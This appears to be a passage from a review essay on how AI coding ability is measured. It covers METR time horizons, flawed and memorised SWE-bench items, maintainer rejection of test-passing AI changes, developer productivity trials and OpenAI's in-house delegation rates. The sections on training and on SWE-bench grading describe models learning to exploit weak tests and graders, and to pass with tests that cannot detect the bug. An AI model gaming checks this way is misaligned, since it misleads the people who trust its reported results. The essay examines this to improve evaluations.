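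The arithmetic is right, but tenfold may be too much. METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, which should already make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. Still, an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five shouldn't rely heavily on METR's 80% figures, especially for long tasks.

Most of these objections affect the horizons more than their growth rate. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues argued in their original paper that even if the horizons were off by a factor of ten, within a decade models would still be doing a large share of software tasks that take days or weeks. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months of progress at the 2025 rate and 12 months at the newer one. In the critique of the 80% horizons, the correction likewise changed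 forecasts by no more than about a year.

Continued exponential growth is less certain. METR reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and it has seen no sign of growth levelling off. According to the same critique, METR's data can't be used to tell such paths apart. The paths are similar over the period already measured but differ greatly over the next few years, so a good fit to past models is weak evidence about which path future models will follow.

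An employer deciding what to delegate now needs to know the current horizon more than how fast it is growing. If the estimate is ten times too high, a model that seems able to do three days of a newcomer's work could manage only a few hours of it.

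## Passing the tests and being accepted by a maintainer

METR's time horizons come from tasks that a computer can score, but in most software projects a maintainer decides whether to accept a change. By September 2026, the best model passed the tests on 97% of the problems in a well-known benchmark of real bug reports. But when METR showed maintainers changes that 2024 and 2025 models had written and that passed the tests, the maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject good human work.

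### How a bug report becomes an automatic test

GitHub is a website where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and anyone with a fix can submit a pull request, a proposed change to the code that a maintainer can merge or reject. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned past issues and pull requests into a benchmark.

SWE-bench draws its problems from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. It includes only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, since those tests probably check the fix. At least one test also had to fail before the fix and pass after it, which left 2,294 problems.

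For each problem, a model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change without seeing the tests. The change succeeds only if it passes the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, as well as the tests that already passed, which catch damage to the rest of the program.

One problem comes from Sphinx, a tool that builds documentation pages from notes in a program's code. A user reported that Sphinx formatted sections headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The human fix made the relevant function check the setting first, as the function for ordinary parameters already did. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained on similar pull requests, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The attempt failed a test that turns the setting off and compares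 the resulting documentation with the correct version. Someone who tried only the case in the bug report might have thought the problem was solved.

### From 2% to 97%

The best model in the 2023 study, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. It received the issue and some files chosen by a search program, then wrote a single change. It couldn't run code or look around the project. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, it solved only 4.8%.

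In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on this set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because so many score near the top.

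Some of the rise since 2023 came from running the models as coding agents. Most of the tasks are also short. A person would need less than an hour for 455 of the 500, and more than four hours for only three.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because some tests rejected correct solutions and because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data.

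To check the tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details missing from the description. In a problem from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that uses any other name fails even if it works. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out. One change to the mathematics program SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

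The 12 projects are public, and many AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible without inside knowledge. It then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. One of these problems came from Grosse's report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Given only the problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word.

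The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the set, so a model that had never seen the answers should have struggled to score much above 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but earlier put the error rate at only 5–10%. Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered the original fixes or become good at guessing what a project's tests expect, or the flaws may have been less serious than OpenAI thought. The rise from about 80% to 97% is therefore weak evidence of better engineering.

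OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. In some of them, the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass.

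### Human review of the same changes

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and averaged 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a simple harness, passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the model's changes by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found that none was ready to merge.

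| Fault | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or style-check errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor-quality code | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the first row, the changes that passed had nearly as many faults as those that failed. The percentages are very rough because only four changes passed, but all 15 changes had at least three of the five faults.

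METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 changes ready to merge, or 26 minutes for one that had passed the tests. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the maintainers' average time, so a passing change could still save work if it didn't take too long to review. METR is cautious about these estimates, which its own reviewers made without the original programmers. The tasks came from METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. Both projects have strict standards, and a company might accept rougher code for a small internal tool.

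### Changes that maintainers would reject

In METR's larger follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

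Reviewers also reject good human work, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Their standards may have changed since then, and maintainers also disagree about the finishing touches. On average, they thought the human fixes were about 90% of the way to being acceptable.

Maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes and between a third and a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR treated 68% as full marks, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and roughly half of the test-passing changes weren't good enough to merge. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests cut the time horizon on these problems from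 about 50 minutes to about 8.

The human fixes had an advantage because they had already been through review. When a programmer first submitted a fix for the Django username bug, a reviewer objected that the tests didn't cover a line break at the start of a name. The programmer checked, found that the old code already handled that case, and undid part of the change. METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems, and doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on agents.

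METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. It had found missing tests in all four test-passing changes in 2025.

The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may reflect that person's standards. But maintainers' scores were well below test scores in all three projects, so the overall result doesn't depend on one strict reviewer.

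In the study, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Claude Opus 4, mainly because maintainers had fewer complaints about its code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect. The study included no models from 2026, so the rejection rate could be quite different for current models.

### What the tests miss

A test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. Two changes that produce the same results will therefore both pass or both fail, even if one is far harder to read or modify. Maintainers care about the difference because they or their colleagues will have to work with the code later.

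One of METR's 2025 tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The maintainer's version calls another function to count the characters. Claude's version adds a new function that finds and counts the boundaries between characters. This duplicates logic, so a programmer who later finds a mistake in the counting may have to correct it in two places. Claude also added three input checks that the maintainer's version doesn't have. Each is harmless, but unnecessary code accumulates, and programmers have to read it whenever they change the function.

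Jimenez and colleagues had noticed similar patterns in 2023. Models wrote basic Python instead of using functions the project already had, and did not follow its conventions, such as how one file should refer to another. The human fixes often also improved the code's structure, which prevented future problems, but a test for the original bug would not measure that improvement.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that is invisible when the program runs. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines directly to the screen's error output. The user sees the same message as if every line had gone through the function. But if a maintainer later changes the function to send warnings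 to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there.

SWE-bench also grades every change with the project's own tests and ignores any the agent writes. An agent can therefore succeed without submitting tests, or with tests that would pass even if the bug were still there. Missing documentation doesn't affect the score either, although other programmers may need documentation to use a new feature.

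### Why training can leave these faults in place

On coding tasks, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write solutions like the ones that passed the tests. If a tidy solution and an untidy one both pass, they earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour the tidy one.

Training could even encourage some faults. Changing a function that many parts of a program use might break an existing test, while writing a slightly different copy of it is safer. If copying passes the tests more often, training will reward it, even though it leaves the project with two functions to maintain.

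Models that pass more tests don't always write better code. Senior SWE-Bench scores the same tasks with and without counting design and taste. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks on the basic measure and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. When design and taste counted too, GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9% and Fable 5 only to 29.1%. An employer choosing by the basic score would have picked the model that was worse at producing code a senior engineer would want.

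The two companies may have rewarded different things when training their models. A developer can reward quality directly by having another language model grade each solution against written criteria. METR argued in 2025 that if such graders work well, the gap between passing tests and satisfying reviewers is less likely to last. But a model can learn to get high grades without writing better code, just as it can learn to exploit weak tests.

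### FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin, released the first version of FrontierCode in June 2026 and the second on 27 October.

More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, they also wrote a list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. A change that passes them all is scored by the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so one that misses some minor points of style might score 80%.

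Several of the checks target faults that ordinary tests miss. The benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. It can also limit which files an agent may edit and how many lines it may add. A language model reviews whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. For some tasks, another model adjusts the tests to match the function names the agent chose, which avoids the problem OpenAI found with Pylint.

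Each developer also tests their own grading by submitting a deliberately bad solution to see whether it passes, and a good but unusual one to see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks and stricter criteria. The instructions omit more details, as a colleague's request might. For example, an issue may describe a bug in one place when the same bug also exists in similar code, and a thorough agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 47.5% to 26.3%.

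Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells its own coding model. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. SWE-2 then scored only 23.9% on version 2.0, so the new benchmark doesn't seem to favour Cognition's model.

Opus 5.5 had the highest score on version 2.0 in Cognition's October results, at 45.5%. This is the average mark its changes earned, not the share that maintainers would merge. A change that fails a blocker scores zero and no change can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of the changes must have cleared every blocker. If those changes earned 85% of the marks on average, about 54% of all changes would have cleared every blocker. Someone using Opus 5.5 for similar work can therefore expect to send back or repair roughly half of its changes.

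Cognition's results include no human score for comparison. Its researchers solved a random selection of the first version's tasks to check that the instructions were clear, but Lu and colleagues don't report how well they did. A good engineer wouldn't necessarily score 100%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition's checks often found cases that the original programmers had overlooked. One of the original changes contained a security hole. Many of them might therefore fail a blocker, even though human programmers wrote them and a maintainer accepted them.

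For a fair human score, strong engineers who hadn't seen the tasks would need to work from the same short instructions, with one attempt each and the same grading. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes that had already been through review, so a skilled newcomer's first attempt could easily score well below 100%. Opus 5.5 might already match such an engineer. It probably still trails the maintainers who wrote the tasks, since they know the code and chose the criteria.

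## Trials with developers who have and lack AI tools

Productivity trials measure how much time an AI tool saves a person, not whether the tool could do the job alone. An engineer who writes better code than an agent may still get more done by using one. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Later tools probably save such developers time, but it is unclear how much, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI for a trial.

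### When an unreliable agent saves time

Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand, and an agent gets it right half the time. The developer spends 5 minutes writing instructions and 10 checking the result, and does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. The average time is then 5 + 10 + ½ × 60 = 45 minutes, 15 minutes less than by hand. If checking takes 30 minutes instead, the average rises to 65 minutes, and the developer would be faster without the agent, even though its success rate hasn't changed.

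Suppose a developer needs time T to do a task by hand, an AI agent succeeds at it with probability p, and the developer spends time c instructing the agent and checking its work. If the developer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time with the agent is c + (1 − p)T, so the agent saves time only if c is less than pT.

Experts find this condition harder to meet because they work fast. A task might take a newcomer five hours and a maintainer half an hour, a ratio within the range METR found on its own code. If the agent succeeds half the time, using it saves time on average only when instructions and checking take less than 150 minutes for the newcomer or 15 minutes for the maintainer.

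Developers can also repair a bad change instead of starting again. METR estimates that repairing the Claude 3.7 Sonnet changes described earlier would have taken about 36 minutes less on average than doing such tasks by hand. A maintainer who spent less than that on instructions, waiting and review would have saved time, even though the agent never finished the job. In the trial that those tasks came from, however, AI slowed the developers down.

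### Sixteen developers on projects they knew well

In a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests, split any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task.

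Many other trials count lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts without increasing the work done, because developers may write longer code or split a change into several smaller ones. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly deciding whether AI was allowed, then measuring how long the task took. That time included any changes reviewers later requested, so submitting poor work wasn't an easy way to save time.

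On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developers completed 136 tasks where AI was allowed and 110 where it wasn't.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
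| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured increase in task time is 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 48.

The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not AI was allowed. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and using it for weeks barely changed their minds. Surveys that ask engineers how much AI helps them may have the same problem.

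### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues labelled 84 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

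The trial examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

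The second explanation fits the calculation above, since a developer who already knows the fix has little time to save. But 246 tasks are too few to test each explanation properly, and Becker and colleagues call this part of the analysis speculative.

Inexperience with Cursor is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those with prior experience slowed down by a similar amount, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Months of practice might still have helped.

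The developers mostly used leading models of the time, but these used much less test-time compute per task than they could have. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable or faster models, or better prompting, could speed up developers even on these projects.

The sample is a more serious limitation. People who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to join a study that banned it half the time, and 16 developers can't represent a whole profession. The estimates for individuals were far too wide to be useful. One participant, who commented on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, had an estimate that ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up. The participant also reported often looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, though less so during the study.

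The result therefore applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say it is consistent with large speed-ups on new, small projects or in unfamiliar code. Other trials found gains in different settings. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than a control group. The task, writing a very basic web server that passed tests the developers could see, is much easier to hand to an AI than most engineering work.

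A much larger randomised trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no measurable speed-up. This makes METR's result less of an outlier, because both trials found that AI did little for the developers who knew the code best.

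### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects together completed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were unreliable.

The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but the estimate for the returning group is far from the earlier 19% slowdown.

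METR (2026) thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A hypothetical example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on 70% of their work and 60% on the other 30%, for an overall saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps the tasks in that 30% out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 5%.

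METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. Task times also became harder to measure because developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear how much of that time to count toward each task.

The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* looked for larger gains within the data. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save them at least an hour. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. This supports METR's worry about missing tasks, since AI saved more time on the kind of task developers were tempted to hold back. Even so, the gains observable in the trial were modest.

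METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is plausible given the missing tasks, but the measured results alone don't rule out a small slowdown, so the conclusion relies on METR's judgement about the bias.

Another bias goes the other way. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI would now be slower without it than engineers were before they had it. If so, a new trial could find a large speed-up partly because its no-AI group is out of practice. An employer deciding whether to give its current staff AI can ignore this, because its staff may be out of practice too. But the trial would overstate how much better an engineer with AI is than a strong engineer from 2022.

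METR listed several ways to redesign the experiment. It could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, or assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Assigning developers this way would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but would probably deter even more of those who depend on AI. METR also considered giving everyone the same fixed task.

### What developers think they gain

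Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from surveys because there was no reliable trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. On one question, the median worker estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

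METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. The 2025 trial, in which developers felt faster but worked more slowly, may have influenced them. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and thought the highest claims were probably exaggerated.

Gains in speed and value can differ even when people report both accurately. In a May note on task substitution, METR separates the speedup on tasks people did before they had AI, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. For example, an engineer with an agent might build ten small charts in a day that would each have taken a day by hand. The engineer is ten times as fast at making charts, but has produced less than ten days' worth of value if none of the charts was worth a day's work.

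*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The data have no control group, so AI may not have caused all of these increases. However, they suggest that some of the time one developer saves may become extra work for a colleague.

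### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Most of the first group switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro.

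The main measure was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers who lost access opened pull requests at about the same rate throughout: 4.8 a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned.

Merge rates are a poor measure of productivity here. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so no model could have raised the rate by more than about seven points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge mostly shows that developers accepted their own work. Someone with a better model might also have chosen harder tasks or finished earlier in the day, and neither would raise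 the merge rate.

Hua also examined what happened when developers upgraded from one Claude model to the next. They merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who didn't switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. The title's claim that better models "did not get more work done" is too strong, since a gain of 10% would fit the data. But the study makes it less likely that each new model greatly increases the number of merged pull requests.

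### The same task with an older and a newer model

METR's pilot of 30 November 2026 gave everyone an AI model and used a fixed task, which prevents developers from holding back the work where AI helps most. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* explains that comparing people who have one model with people who have the next lets researchers create new tasks without having to find people willing to work unaided.

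In that pilot, participants tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The Claude Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Claude Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making them 1.8 times as fast. METR counted only active human time, which should help with the timing problem from the second trial, when people did other work while an agent ran.

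Progress is often slow late in an optimisation task, so a small advantage in quality can save hours. A speed-up of 1.8 times therefore doesn't mean that the newer model's users produced a script that runs 1.8 times as fast. If the Opus 4.6 group's script improved by only 2% between 4.4 and 8 hours, the Fable 5 group would need to be 2% ahead at 4.4 hours to show the same speed-up.

The pilot found a much clearer benefit from Fable 5 than Hua did, but it compared Fable 5 with an older model. Its task was also easy to score automatically, and participants couldn't switch to different work. An engineering team that mainly speeds up training scripts could reasonably expect a benefit closer to METR's figure. Neither study gives a useful estimate for a maintainer who mostly reviews other people's changes.

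## How much delegated company work agents finish unaided

OpenAI has estimated how often its research staff can hand a whole task to an agent and get it back finished, which productivity trials don't show. In October 2026, agents there finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help. That was double the share in March, but well below what benchmarks imply for tasks of that length. Much of the gap with benchmarks probably comes from how companies assign and judge work.

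### How OpenAI counts a finished task

Employees delegate tasks to agents during their normal work rather than as tests, so someone has to decide afterwards how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, takes its subtitle from a common phrase for AI being good at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. The first *Research acceleration* report, published that September, explains the method. OpenAI takes sessions in which its researchers used coding agents and groups the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. An AI agent acting as a classifier then looks for evidence of how each task turned out. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure, so many of the tasks are probably ordinary software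 engineering.

This lets OpenAI study far more real work than it could pay people to repeat. But the length and outcome of each task are estimates made by the company that sells the agents.

OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. If the classifier couldn't judge the outcome of 30% of the two-to-four-hour tasks (an invented figure), a 46% success rate among the rest would mean that agents finished between 32% and 62% of all such tasks. The true figure would be near the bottom of that range if researchers tend to abandon failed sessions without comment, and near the top if they tend to take a good result and leave.

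The unaided figure excludes any task in which a human intervened, and an intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of joint debugging. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that proportion held in March, when agents finished 13% of such tasks alone, they finished more than 26% with or without help. A company that wants to run agents overnight needs the unaided figure, but one whose engineers are available to help may care more about the combined figure.

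People don't finish all their work unaided either. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run, though attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers who got help there would still normally be credited with finishing the task. OpenAI's figures also don't include a human success rate, so they can't show whether agents do worse than engineers working without help.

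### Success by length and by type of work

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours finished unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours finished unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The first two rows are OpenAI's estimates, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two come from applying METR's formula to those percentages, assuming every task is in the middle of its band, at 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

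For October, the log odds of success are −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one, so they fall by 0.46 when task length doubles. At that rate, they reach zero (50% success) about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours, and 1.39 (80% success) about 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours.

On this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. METR's latest benchmark doubling time is 3.6 months, and its original trend was seven. The 80% horizon barely moved because the curve became flatter. The 80% figures are much less certain, since they lie far outside the two bands and assume that the formula still holds for 15-minute tasks.

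The rise makes delegation worthwhile for more tasks. If a person redoes a three-hour task whenever the agent fails, delegating it in March saved time on average only when giving instructions and checking the work took less than 41 minutes. By October, that limit had risen to 83 minutes.

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes writing such code as core software engineering.

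Monitoring a training run has a fairly clear goal, which is to notice from a stream of measurements when something goes wrong. Serving code has to fit into a large system that is already in use, and some mistakes appear only when many requests arrive at once, which an agent may have no safe way to reproduce. Inability to write fast code is a less likely explanation, because agents do well on Anthropic's hiring test and other stand-alone optimisation problems. But researchers might also give agents mainly the hard serving code, because they write the easy parts themselves or finished them long ago.

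OpenAI's researchers also complained about bad code from the agents. A colleague may still have to clean up after a task that counts as a success, as METR's maintainers found with changes that passed every test.

Failed attempts also cost money. In mid-August, the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day by November. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. A growing number of researchers were also running four or more agents at once, which makes each request for help more disruptive.

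In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the intern works under human direction on well-defined tasks. The 35% rate covers whatever researchers happened to ask for, and it doesn't count a task as a success if the agent needed direction.

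### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers changed what they delegated during the year, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure model improvement alone. Employees learn what agents are good at, and they also delegate more ambitious work as the agents improve. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving each new model the same tasks.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of easy three-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 30% of the tasks people give it are easy, its overall success rate is 25%. If people learn to choose better and 80% of the tasks are easy, the same agent's success rate doubles to 50%.

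Now suppose a better model succeeds at 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. People trust it more, so only 30% of the tasks they give it are easy. Its overall success rate is 45%, lower than the old model's 50%, even though it is much better at both kinds of task.

The September report gives some evidence for both effects at OpenAI. It found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which should lower the success rate within a band if the newly delegated tasks are harder. In January, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August, all categories of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, the work at which agents later succeeded 79% of the time.

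A shift towards monitoring is unlikely to explain the whole rise. At the October success rates, moving a tenth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the average by 5.4 percentage points. A rise of 23 points would require 43% of all tasks to move in seven months. Better models, better harnesses and more skilful delegation probably all contributed, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

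A company could measure how much delegated work agents finish unaided by saving a random sample of its old requests, with the code as it stood at the time, and giving them to each new model. The test would leave out the conversation around each task, but every model would get the same tasks.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, from September, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) questions whether AI will rapidly speed up its own development. His November critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the in-house data to argue against forecasts that extend METR's trend. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

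The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but that some parts of this work are becoming automated, with humans still involved.

Each of Naam's factors is a ratio of two horizons. The lower number is the task length at which agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time. The upper number is a prediction of what METR would measure for the same model. The prediction is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Many older models have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, so the relationship between the two can be used to estimate the horizon of any newer model with an ECI score.

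Naam also compares the in-house figures with the estimated horizon of the best model available from any company on 1 September. That estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's, so the in-house horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller factors are based on the same in-house figures, the companies' own models had predicted horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. Using the best model from any company instead of the company's own therefore makes the factors about four times larger.

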